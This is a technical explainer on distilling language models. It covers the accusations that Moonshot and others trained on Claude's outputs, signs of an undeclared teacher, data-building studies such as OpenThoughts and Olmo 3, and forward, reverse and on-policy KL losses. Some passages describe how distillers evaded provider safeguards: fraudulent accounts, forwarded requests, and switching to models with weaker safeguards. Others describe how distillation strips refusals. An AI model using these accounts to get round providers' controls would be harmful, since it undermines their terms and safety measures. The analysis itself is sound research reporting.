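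The second point is correct for at least one company. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot had released that model's weights for others to use, though, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Whether a developer had permission matters legally and commercially, but it doesn't affect what a student model learns from the text.

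### Did Claude Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

The most disputed case concerns Kimi K3, a very large open model Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reports that a week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3. Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest publicly available model at the time. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim and called the amount of Fable data "significant".

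Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had gone public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his post. But Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9, according to a notice reproduced by Willison (2026). It withdrew the model three days later because of American export controls and restored it on July 1, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anyone who collected answers in those three days had about five weeks to use them before K3's release.

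The timing does not rule out some use of Fable. Five weeks is far too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but it could be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. At the average rate that Anthropic reported for Moonshot, three days would yield about 750,000 exchanges, which could be a useful amount of text.

Lambert thinks it does make a large effect unlikely. He argues that distillation matters most in SFT, which is only the start of a long process of generating more data, filtering it and running RL. Given K3's schedule, he thinks Fable probably had no impact as a teacher. This is an expert's judgment about how developers usually work, and Lambert does not claim to have seen Moonshot's records.

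Anthropic's account gives little support to the government's claim about Fable. Anthropic should be able to see any heavy use of Fable in its logs, but it says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older and cheaper line of Claude models. It discusses Fable in only one distillation case, that of Z.ai, which it says tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up. Opus had been available long enough to influence K3 at every stage after pretraining, so Moonshot could have trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs even if the claim about Fable is wrong.

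### How much difference a stronger teacher makes

Kratsios argued in an April memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The text itself is cheap. At Fable's full public price of $50 per million output tokens, which Fortune reported, a set as long as R1's would cost about $215,000.

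Lambert thinks the benefit is also shrinking. When developers did little RL, SFT accounted for most of the improvement over the base model, so a good teacher made a large difference. Developers now get much more of the final performance from RL, and using an expensive model such as Fable to grade answers throughout RL would cost too much for an uncertain gain. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. The teams behind two open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, struggled to update their training recipes with the strongest models and sometimes got better results from a smaller one.

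Part of this argument may be out of date. Lambert dismissed reports that DeepSeek used Claude in an RL pipeline on the grounds that there were so few samples, which is consistent with Anthropic's February figure of 150,000 exchanges. The September figure is 12.1 million in two weeks, though Anthropic does not say how many of those were forwarded customer requests. Anthropic also says its own research found that distillation brought significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. It gives no scores, so readers can't compare those gains with the gains from RL.

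Lambert makes an exception for subjects that are new to the student model. For instance, a developer whose model is weak at research-level physics could first train it on a stronger model's solutions, then use RL to improve on them. NVIDIA's results for office work are consistent with this, since much of its student's gain depended on first training briefly on an outside model's text. This early training can matter a great deal even if most of the later training is the developer's own.

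Only a model's developer could determine how much the outside text contributed, by training the model once with that text and once without it. None of the accused companies has published such a comparison for Claude's outputs. Until one does, claims that distillation is the core of their work, or that it hardly matters, are guesses.

### Signs in the model itself

Outsiders who suspect that a model had an undeclared teacher usually start with its outputs about its identity. Some Chinese models, for example, identify themselves as Claude. Lambert explains that a model trained by next-token prediction on many of Claude's answers learns which words often occur together, including "I'm Claude". He thinks this behavior comes mainly from SFT data that includes the teacher's reasoning.

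A model may also call itself Claude for other reasons. It can pick up the name from web pages in pretraining, as DeepSeek-R1 may have done with OpenAI's name. The developer may have used a public dataset without knowing which model wrote it, or the text may have come from an intermediate teacher that had itself learned from Claude. Anthropic's September report raises another possibility, that a company forwards some requests to Claude, so a user who asks the company's chatbot for its name may be talking to Claude.

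A few tests can narrow down why a model calls itself Claude. Testing downloaded weights, with no instructions about the model's identity, rules out forwarding. Testing the base model as well helps to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages. If the base model calls itself Claude about as often as the finished model does, web text is a likely cause. If only the finished model does, SFT data is more likely, though this doesn't show who collected the data or whether they had permission. A correct name is only weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on Claude's outputs, because a developer can delete every mention of "Claude" from the data with a simple text search.

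Similarity between outputs is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. Researchers can compare two models' phrasing, the structure of their answers or their mistakes. Shared mistakes are more informative than shared correct answers, since any two good models will get many of the same questions right. But models also resemble each other because they trained on the same web pages and public datasets. Suppose that a suspected student chooses the same answer as Claude on 80% of ambiguous questions. That would be weak evidence if models with no known connection to Claude agreed with it 76% of the time, so a fair test needs to include such models for comparison. Researchers should also try the test on models with documented teachers, such as Nemotron 3 Ultra, to see how often it identifies the right one.

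Benchmark scores are even weaker evidence. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* describes a Z.ai model that does very well on well-known tests but less well on tests that developers can't easily prepare for, and gives the opinion that heavy distillation from Claude Opus is almost certain. That may be right, but training on problems that resemble the well-known tests would produce the same pattern without Claude's outputs.

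### What providers do about it

Providers look for unusual patterns in traffic, such as many accounts sending similar requests about one narrow skill. They can then block the requests, close the accounts or ask users to prove who they are. Anthropic also shares technical details with other companies and the authorities. Providers can also make outputs less useful for training a student model. For example, Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text.

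Safeguards against misuse can also affect which teacher a distiller chooses. Anthropic says that when Z.ai gave up on distilling Fable's cybersecurity skills, its staff switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker. The safeguards protected Fable, but the student may have learned from a less cautious model. Anthropic again warns that distilled models do not inherit Claude's safeguards.

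The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend the more aggressive step of subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could also affect people who aren't distilling, such as researchers who measure refusals. They may send thousands of similar prompts in a short time, which can look much like a distillation campaign to an automated detector. A researcher whom the provider blocks will notice the problem, but one who receives quietly altered answers may publish a refusal rate that doesn't apply to the model ordinary users get.

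## Choosing a teacher and producing the data

A developer who wants to train a student on a teacher's text has to collect prompts, choose the teacher, sample its answers, filter them, remove duplicates and test questions, and record where each item came from. Companies rarely publish enough to show which of these steps matter. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed public comparison in *OpenThoughts*. They built OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples, of which 850,000 are in math, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science.

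Before building the full set, they ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each one they changed a single step, produced a trial set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on it and averaged its scores on eight math, code and science tests. The teacher's answers for one trial set cost about $300. They chose the best option for each step before moving to the next. They compared teachers last, so most earlier comparisons used DeepSeek-R1's answers, and what worked best with R1 may not work best with another teacher. None of the eight tests measured safety, so the experiments could not show whether a step weakened refusals.

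### Collecting prompts

Lambert says getting prompts is now often the hardest part of making an SFT set. People can write them, a model can invent them, or a model can turn existing text, such as a textbook page, into questions. Guha and colleagues compared 62 sources and found that none of these methods was clearly best. In math, students trained on model-written questions from the best source scored 58.8, and those trained on human-written questions scored 58.5. The choice of source mattered much more, with a 17-point gap between the best and worst sources of code questions.

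Students trained on code questions from the two best sources scored about 5 points higher than students trained on questions from sixteen sources. Choosing harder questions also helped. For code, the researchers used difficulty ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For math and science, they kept the questions to which another OpenAI model gave the longest answers. In math and code, selecting questions this way raised scores by 4 to 6 points compared with selecting them at random.

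### Why a stronger model can be a worse teacher

For the final set, Guha and colleagues chose QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, over the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Its students beat R1's by 1.9 points when the trial set was code and 2.6 points when it was math. R1 was only slightly stronger, averaging 65.3 on twelve tests to QwQ's 64.2, and QwQ was ahead on several of the math tests.

Using an existing set of 1,000 questions, the researchers trained one student on R1's reasoning and another on the reasoning of Claude 3.7, a commercial model. The two teachers performed about equally well on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but R1's student scored 63.6 and Claude's scored 51.5.

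Students sometimes score badly only because of formatting they learned from their teacher. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus did well in math, but students trained on its code answers scored 0.5 on code tests. Phi often leaves out the label that marks a block of code, and its students probably learned to do the same. The testing software counts unlabeled code as wrong.

The clearest case of a strong model failing as a teacher comes from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team had already fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter student that averaged 70.3 on ten tests, while Qwen3-32B averaged 83.2. Fine-tuning the student further on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered its score to 64.5. The team suspected that these answers were worse than the ones the student had already seen. They then paired each Qwen3-32B answer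 with one from a tiny Qwen model and trained the student to prefer the Qwen3-32B answer. This raised the student's score to 72.9, so Qwen3-32B's answers were still useful for training, even though simply imitating them had not helped.

A teacher's answers can also be too long or too difficult for the student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) had several teachers solve the same 7,500 math problems and trained students of different sizes on the solutions. The table shows the Qwen2.5 students' average scores on five math tests. An early version of QwQ-32B produced the long reasoning, and an ordinary chat model of the same size produced the short reasoning. The larger teacher had 72 billion parameters and the smaller one 3 billion.

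| Student's parameters | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Larger teacher | Smaller teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short reasoning than from long reasoning, and the two smallest learned more from the smaller teacher. Li and colleagues think small models learn best from text close to what they would write themselves and lack the knowledge to follow advanced solutions. Long reasoning did less harm to a small model that specialized in math, which supports this explanation. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, higher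 than with either kind alone.

Larger students need long reasoning in their training examples. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages that reconsidered earlier steps, the average example shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the 7-billion-parameter student's average score fell by half. A developer therefore can't choose a teacher from a ranking of models, and should first train the intended student on a small sample of each candidate's outputs.

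The strongest models may not be available as teachers, because providers of closed models stopped returning the full reasoning. Lambert says data without the full reasoning is very hard to train on. Anyone who downloads an open model can record all of its reasoning, which is one reason developers increasingly choose open teachers.

### Permission to train on the answers

Commercial providers' terms often forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. OpenAI had such a rule in 2023, and Taori and colleagues gave it as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research. Open models come with a license instead, such as QwQ-32B's Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and places no limits on training with the model's outputs.

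Developers can look up some of these permissions on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. It keeps a list of models whose licenses allow training on their outputs. Customers can also set a request to use only models on the list (Goyal, 2025, *Distillable Models and Synthetic Data Pipelines with NeMo Data Designer*). OpenRouter gets the license information from the models' developers and providers.

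A list like this covers the teacher but not the prompts. Guha and colleagues published the licenses of their sources, and more than a dozen of those sources are organic chemistry textbooks marked "all rights reserved". Ettinger and colleagues later removed examples with noncommercial or unclear licenses from their own data but kept about 99,000 of OpenThoughts3's 100,000 science examples, so they evidently did not treat the textbook questions as a problem. The models that help prepare the data have terms of use too. OpenAI's models wrote and selected many of the OpenThoughts3 questions, although an open model wrote every answer.

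Nor does a license say anything about how often the teacher refuses harmful requests.

### Sampling and filtering answers

A teacher will usually give different answers if it answers the same prompt several times. Guha and colleagues used sixteen answers per question in their final dataset. In science trials with 31,600 examples, students trained on sixteen answers to each of about 2,000 questions did about as well as students trained on one answer to each of 31,600 questions. The main benefit is that a developer with few good prompts can make sixteen times as many examples from them.

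Sampling several answers to the same prompt also shows how consistent the teacher is. In a side experiment, R1 judged whether Supreme Court opinions were liberal or conservative, and was right 74% of the time. The researchers had it judge 2,000 opinions five times each and kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. A small Qwen model trained on those answers was right 82% of the time, better than its teacher and almost as good as a student trained on data checked against expert labels. A developer could also sample repeatedly to find out how often a teacher refuses a borderline request.

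Checking answers for errors helped less than expected. In the filtering experiments, Guha and colleagues generated twice as many answers as they needed and tested various rules for choosing which half to keep. In math, students trained on answers that a GPT model had approved averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 for students trained on a random half. No rule in any subject clearly beat keeping everything, so the final set has no answer filter and must contain some wrong answers.

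This finding may not apply to larger students. In a test on their first dataset, verification lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32-billion-parameter student's from 62.1 to 64.5. The finding is also based on math, code and science tests, so it may not apply to harmful answers to dangerous questions. Those are a different kind of error from a wrong algebra step, which may still teach a student something useful about reasoning.

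### What filters can detect

Most filters look for certain words, topics or wrong answers, and Ettinger and colleagues used all three kinds. They removed answers that mentioned other developers, were repetitive or contained many Chinese characters. They sorted prompts by topic and dropped requests their model could not meet, such as requests for images. For code, they ran each program to see whether it worked.

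Such filters check one example at a time, so they miss patterns that appear only across many examples. While preparing data for reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues found that one fictional character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times in a set of about 58,000 conversations. No single conversation with Natsuki looks wrong, and they noticed the problem only when they counted the names. They then limited each character to ten appearances.

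A teacher's bias can be just as hard to spot. If a teacher recommends one company's products slightly too often, each recommendation may still be reasonable on its own. Developers can look for such patterns by comparing the teacher's totals with another teacher's, but only if they know what to count. Some traits also reach the student through data that shows no visible sign of them.

### Duplicates, test questions and records

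Developers remove duplicates so that repeated questions don't get too much weight. The benefit was small in OpenThoughts3, where Guha and colleagues removed exact duplicates from the math and science questions but did not deduplicate the code questions.

Removing test questions matters more, because a student that has seen them will look better than it is. The researchers discarded any example that shared a run of 13 tokens with a test question, or whose text was at least 75% similar to one. To check the method, they mixed 3,092 test questions, some reworded, with 3,000 new ones. The method missed 12 of the test questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the new ones.

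Public datasets can contain entire test sets, as Ettinger and colleagues found when they searched their mid-training data. Removing these test sets lowered some scores substantially but left others unchanged, and the score on one leaked math test rose. Training data is also worth searching for safety tests, because a student trained to refuse a test's exact prompts would get a low ASR without becoming safer in general.

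The last step is to record each example's prompt source and license, the exact version of the teacher, the settings used and the filters applied. This record makes it possible to trace a fault or repair the data later. For Olmo 3, for example, Ettinger and colleagues took about 941,000 of the 2.27 million examples in their main SFT set from OpenThoughts3, keeping the repeated math questions. In some examples, QwQ-32B had reached its 16,000-token limit before giving an answer. Because the team knew the teacher and its settings, they could have the same model try again with twice the limit, and they discarded whatever was still unfinished.

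### Harmful prompts, refusals and languages

OpenThoughts3 contains no examples meant to teach safety. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original Qwen model gave fully harmful answers to 14.5% of prompts, and the student did so for 55.5%. The missing safety data is probably only part of the reason, since training on harmless examples can itself weaken refusals.

Ettinger and colleagues included safety examples, which OpenThoughts3 lacked. About 90,000 of their examples, or 4%, pair prompts from three safety datasets with answers by DeepSeek-R1. On their own safety tests, where higher is better, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8 after SFT and the OpenThoughts3 student scored 31.6. The two models also differ in their base models and the rest of their data, so the gap does not measure the effect of the safety examples alone.

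Adding safety examples to a trial set of 100,000 reasoning examples did little harm to a student's other skills. Its average score rose from 39.2 to 40.9, though one of its coding scores fell from 35.4 to 31.7. The larger set also gave the student more training, which could explain the higher average.

Safety training data needs good answers from the teacher as well as harmful prompts. The main filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe don't check whether R1's answers to the safety prompts were safe.

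Filters designed for reasoning data can accidentally remove refusals. Refusals are short, so a rule that keeps the questions with the longest answers will drop most of the prompts a model refuses. A rule that keeps only verified answers has the same effect, because there is no correct answer to check a refusal against. Developers can avoid this by filtering safety examples separately.

Developers can also easily overlook the choice of languages. Olmo 3's set includes about 99,000 multilingual prompts, but its list of sources has no separate safety set in languages other than English. NVIDIA machine-translated safety examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A filter that deletes text in an unwanted language also deletes any refusals in that language. If the student later refuses in English but not in Thai, the cause may be the data rather than the training method.

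### Do students copy only style?

Early results suggested that student models mostly learn their teachers' style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that imitating a commercial model made an open model better at matching its style and following instructions, but did much less for factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing these remaining weaknesses. The paper concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

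Training on full reasoning has since overturned part of this. OpenThoughts3 raised its student's average on twelve tests from 24.0 to 55.3, and its score on a 2025 math competition that wasn't used to guide the design from 8 to 53. But the student started from a stronger base model than those available in 2023, so the reasoning may not account for all of the improvement.

Style and skill are also harder to separate in reasoning models. Li and colleagues found that training on long reasoning most changed the likelihood of words such as "wait" and "but". A model often writes "wait" just before it checks its work, even though such words sound like mannerisms.

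The older criticism still partly applies. Guha and colleagues gave distilled models several versions of simple logic puzzles that could all be solved the same way. A 32-billion-parameter student solved two versions almost every time and another almost never. Its reasoning looked like its teacher's, but the student was much less reliable than its high math scores would suggest. Developers should be careful with refusals too, since a student may copy the wording of a refusal without learning when to refuse.

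### Repeated training on model output

Another worry from the same period was model collapse, the loss of variety that DeepSeek tried to avoid by filtering its web data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) recounts how Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in 2024 by training each model on the output of earlier ones. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls the most extreme form total collapse, where the model ends up always predicting the same token.

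Rare behavior disappears first when a student learns from a sample of its teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher responds to suspicious requests with a question 1% of the time. A sample of 100 of these responses has a 37% chance of containing no questions. If it contains none, a student trained only on that sample has no example to learn from, and a second student trained only on the first one's answers is even less likely to see one.

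The early experiments replaced the old data at every step, which developers rarely do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when each generation trained on the original human data together with all the synthetic data produced so far. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), some later researchers argued that keeping the old data only delays collapse, and others found collapse even when human and synthetic data were mixed. Researchers disagree partly because they use "model collapse" to mean anything from a slightly worse score to a useless model.

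Researchers agree more about the two extremes. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. No single share of real data is safe for every model, so developers who train on their own models' output over several generations need to keep the human data and check whether the models still show rare behavior.

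Training a student once on a different teacher's outputs, as in OpenThoughts3, does not create this kind of loop. But repeated rounds can happen without anyone planning them. Olmo 3 was trained on outputs from QwQ-32B, and other developers can now train their own models on outputs from Olmo 3.

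## Training the student on the teacher's text or probabilities

After choosing the prompts and the teacher, a developer must decide what the student will learn from. The student can imitate text the teacher wrote, match the teacher's probabilities on that text, or write its own text for the teacher to score. These methods need different kinds of access to the teacher, and only scoring trains the student on its own text.

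### Imitating the teacher's text

SFT on a teacher's text uses the ordinary next-token loss. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. For one prompt and one answer, it is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer the teacher wrote, and $T$ is the answer's length in tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and the answer's earlier tokens are $y_{<t}$. The student's probability is $p$, and the logarithm is natural. A teacher's token that the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability.

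### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can train the student on every token the teacher might have written at each position. The usual loss is the forward KL divergence:

$$L_{\text{forward}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} q(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{q(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's probability, and $V$ is the vocabulary, the set of all possible tokens $v$. The teacher still wrote the answer $y$. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

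Lambert shows that SFT has the same goal. Forward KL is the cross-entropy, $-\sum_v q(v) \log p(v)$, minus a term that depends only on the teacher, so reducing either one has the same effect on the student. When the teacher samples a token at random, the SFT loss on that token is an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy. With enough sampled answers, SFT therefore pushes the student toward the teacher's full probabilities. The argument doesn't apply to the translation model of Kim and Rush, whose teacher searched for a single high-probability sentence. A student trained that way learns to concentrate on such sentences.

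### Exposure bias

In both methods, the student trains only on text the teacher wrote. Once people use the student, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

A student may make a sign error on the third line of a math solution. If the teacher never makes that error, none of its solutions show how to notice and fix it. The student then has to continue from text unlike its training examples, which makes another error more likely. Long reasoning examples may help a little because they show the teacher correcting its own mistakes, but those mistakes may differ from the student's.

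The problem grows with length, since a student that departs from the teacher's kind of text once every 1,000 tokens would do so about ten times in a 10,000-token answer. Lambert cites a result from research on training agents by imitation, which shows that if a student errs at a rate $\epsilon$ on the teacher's text, its total error over an answer of $L$ tokens can grow in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$. If the student practices on its own text and the teacher corrects it, the worst-case total error grows only in proportion to $\epsilon L$, so doubling the length of an answer doubles it instead of quadrupling it. Lambert treats this as an analogy for language models, because the theorem counts right and wrong actions, while distillation compares probabilities.

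### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation gives the student that practice. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) found that it consistently beat common distillation methods on summarization, translation and arithmetic. The student writes an answer, the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Most recent versions use the reverse KL divergence:

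$$L_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, a_{<t}) \log \frac{p(v \mid x, a_{<t})}{q(v \mid x, a_{<t})}$$

Here $a$ is an answer the student wrote, $T$ is its length, and $p$ and $q$ have changed places.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* includes an example in which a small student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan. The student treated this as arithmetic and ignored the melting. The teacher gave low probabilities to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed naturally from what the student had already written. The same could happen with a harmful answer. Once the student has written several sentences of instructions, the teacher may give the next sentence a fairly high probability, so most of the correction has to come at the start.

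### Forward and reverse KL on three tokens

If a student can match its teacher exactly, forward and reverse KL are both zero and the choice between them doesn't matter. A small student usually can't, and the two losses then lead to different approximations of the teacher. The table reuses the earlier request about a neighbor's wifi, with three possible first words and new invented numbers.

| First word of the answer | Teacher | Spread-out student | Concentrated student |
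|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" (a refusal) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| "Ask" (advice to talk to the neighbor) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "First" (instructions) | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| **Forward KL** | | **0.28** | **0.84** |
| **Reverse KL** | | **0.58** | **0.39** |

For the spread-out student, the sums are

$$\text{Forward: } 0.60 \ln\tfrac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.38 \ln\tfrac{0.38}{0.30} + 0.02 \ln\tfrac{0.02}{0.30} = 0.24 + 0.09 - 0.05 = 0.28$$

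$$\text{Reverse: } 0.40 \ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.60} + 0.30 \ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.38} + 0.30 \ln\tfrac{0.30}{0.02} = -0.16 - 0.07 + 0.81 = 0.58$$

Forward KL weights each word by the teacher's probability. The teacher produces "Ask" 38% of the time, but the concentrated student almost never does, which adds 1.12 to its loss. A student can avoid such losses by giving some probability to everything the teacher might produce, even if this also gives some to words the teacher rarely produces. Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability, so most of the spread-out student's loss comes from producing "First" too often. A student can reduce that loss by keeping to a few answers that are likely under the teacher.

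Neither student copies the teacher well. The spread-out student gives instructions three times in ten, and the concentrated student refuses almost every time, even though the teacher would often have offered harmless advice.

Developers can choose the direction of KL separately from the source of the text. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) tested the combinations and found that reverse KL gave better scores right after distillation but a worse starting point for later RL. In one test, a small Qwen3 model scored student-written answers of up to 4,096 tokens. During RL, the reverse-KL student's score on a set of math problems fell from about 45% to about 36%, while the forward-KL student's score rose from about 40% to about 45%. The reverse-KL student's answers varied less, which gave RL fewer alternatives to reinforce.

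### One token, a short list or the whole vocabulary

Adding up the loss over a whole vocabulary is expensive, so many developers use only the token the student actually wrote. Its score is

$$A_t = \log q(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \log p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. For the spread-out student, "Sorry" scores +0.41, "Ask" scores +0.24 and "First" scores −2.71. Weighted by how often the student writes each token, the scores average −0.58, which is the negative of the reverse KL. A single score is an estimate of this value that is correct on average but can be far off.

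*DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek used the whole vocabulary. A compromise that needs fewer resources is to use a short list of likely tokens. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that the list comes from the teacher's most likely tokens for forward KL and from the student's for reverse KL. This choice could matter for safety, because a harmful opening may rank high for the student and low for the teacher.

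In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) used reverse KL on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens and had to add a correction. Without it, the loss is lowest when the student gives each listed token only about 37% ($1/e$) of the teacher's probability and moves the rest to tokens that aren't on the list. Using only the sampled token gave similar but slightly better results. Their teachers were closely related to the student, which probably kept the noise low.

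### What access each method needs

| Method | Who writes the text | What the developer needs from the teacher | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Teacher | Text | Once, before training |
| Forward KL on teacher text | Teacher | Text and its probabilities at every position | Once, if the developer can store them |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Its probabilities for the student's text | Throughout training |

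Any service that returns answers provides the text needed for SFT. Probabilities are harder to get. Anthropic has an interface to Claude that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but its field for probabilities is always empty, according to Anthropic's Chinese-language documentation page *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. OpenAI's software library gives a token's probability only if the token is among the 20 most likely, according to its documentation page *Class* on RubyDoc.info. Google's models return between 1 and 20 candidate tokens at each step, according to the documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Those candidates are for text that Google's model is generating, but on-policy distillation needs the model to score text that a student wrote.

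Storing the teacher's probabilities also takes a lot of space. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a forum post, gives the example of a dataset with 270 million tokens of answers and a vocabulary of about 128,000. Storing every probability would take 63 tebibytes, compared with about 1.5 gibibytes for the text of the whole dataset. Keeping only the most likely tokens saves space but misrepresents the rare ones. The post recommends storing about 12 tokens at each position, sampled at random according to the teacher's probabilities, which is accurate on average.

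On-policy distillation avoids storing the teacher's scores in advance, because the student's text changes as it learns and the teacher has to keep running to score it. A company that loses access to a commercial model can still train on the answers it has saved, but it can't continue an on-policy run with that model as the teacher. This gives developers a strong reason to use teachers whose weights they hold.

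On-policy distillation also gives developers less to inspect than SFT. They can't read and filter the teacher's text, because the teacher only scores what the student writes. They also can't tell much from the prompts about what the student will learn. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student on thousands of its own answers to a single calculus problem, and the student came close to its teacher's score on a whole math competition. To trace a fault later, a developer would need to have saved the student's answers, the scores and the exact version of the teacher.

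### Several teachers for one student

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) combines several specialist models in one student. Ma and colleagues, most of them at Xiaomi, tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. They first fine-tuned the base model on a broad mix of data. They then made three copies and trained each with RL in one subject: math, following instructions, or software engineering. These copies became the teachers, and their weights no longer changed. The student started from the same fine-tuned model and repeated this loop:

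1. The training software draws a batch of prompts from all three subjects.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the software records the probability the student gave each token.
3. The software sends each answer to the teacher for that subject.
4. The teacher reads the answer and returns its own probabilities for the same tokens.
5. Training updates the student to reduce the reverse KL, and the updated student answers the next batch.

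Step 5 limited each token's score to between −5 and 5 so that a single surprising token could not dominate an update. The teachers ran as separate services and scored finished answers while the student was still writing others, so scoring added almost no time.

The comparison below is useful because SFT and MOPD used the same teachers and the same starting student.

| Model | AIME 2025 (math) | AIME 2026 (math) | IFBench (instructions) | IFEval (instructions) | SWE-bench Verified (software) |
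|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before this stage | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 84.2 | 35.8 |
| Specialist teachers | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 95.5 | 51.2 |
| SFT on the teachers' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 93.4 | 45.8 |
| RL on all subjects together | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 48.8 |
| MOPD | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 93.8 | 50.4 |

Averaged over the three subjects, MOPD closed 94% of the gap between the student and its teachers, compared with 88% for joint RL and 82% for SFT. Its lead over SFT came mostly from software engineering, where exposure bias should hurt SFT more because an attempt can take up to 50 turns and early mistakes have more time to compound. SFT did about as well as MOPD or better at following instructions. The researchers ran each software and instruction test only once, so small differences on those tests are unreliable.

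DeepSeek-V4 applies the same idea to more than ten teachers. Its loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of teachers, $q_i$ is the probability from teacher $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_i)$ is the reverse KL on the student's text. To use the whole vocabulary without storing 128,000 probabilities per token, DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state, which is 7,168 numbers in the larger V4 model, and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the examples by teacher, so only one teacher's final layer has to be in memory at a time.

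A stronger teacher from outside the family can make the result much worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their math specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that was better at math. When they scored only the sampled token, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6, below its starting point. When they used the list of 64 likely tokens, training broke down after about 18 steps and the score fell to 0.4. The larger model's probabilities were further from the student's at the start, with a KL of about 0.19 per token compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

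Large teachers can still work if the student first learns to write more like them. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models on text from larger ones before on-policy distillation from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, Δ-MOPD, which measures how specialist training changed the teacher and applies only that change to the student's original predictions.

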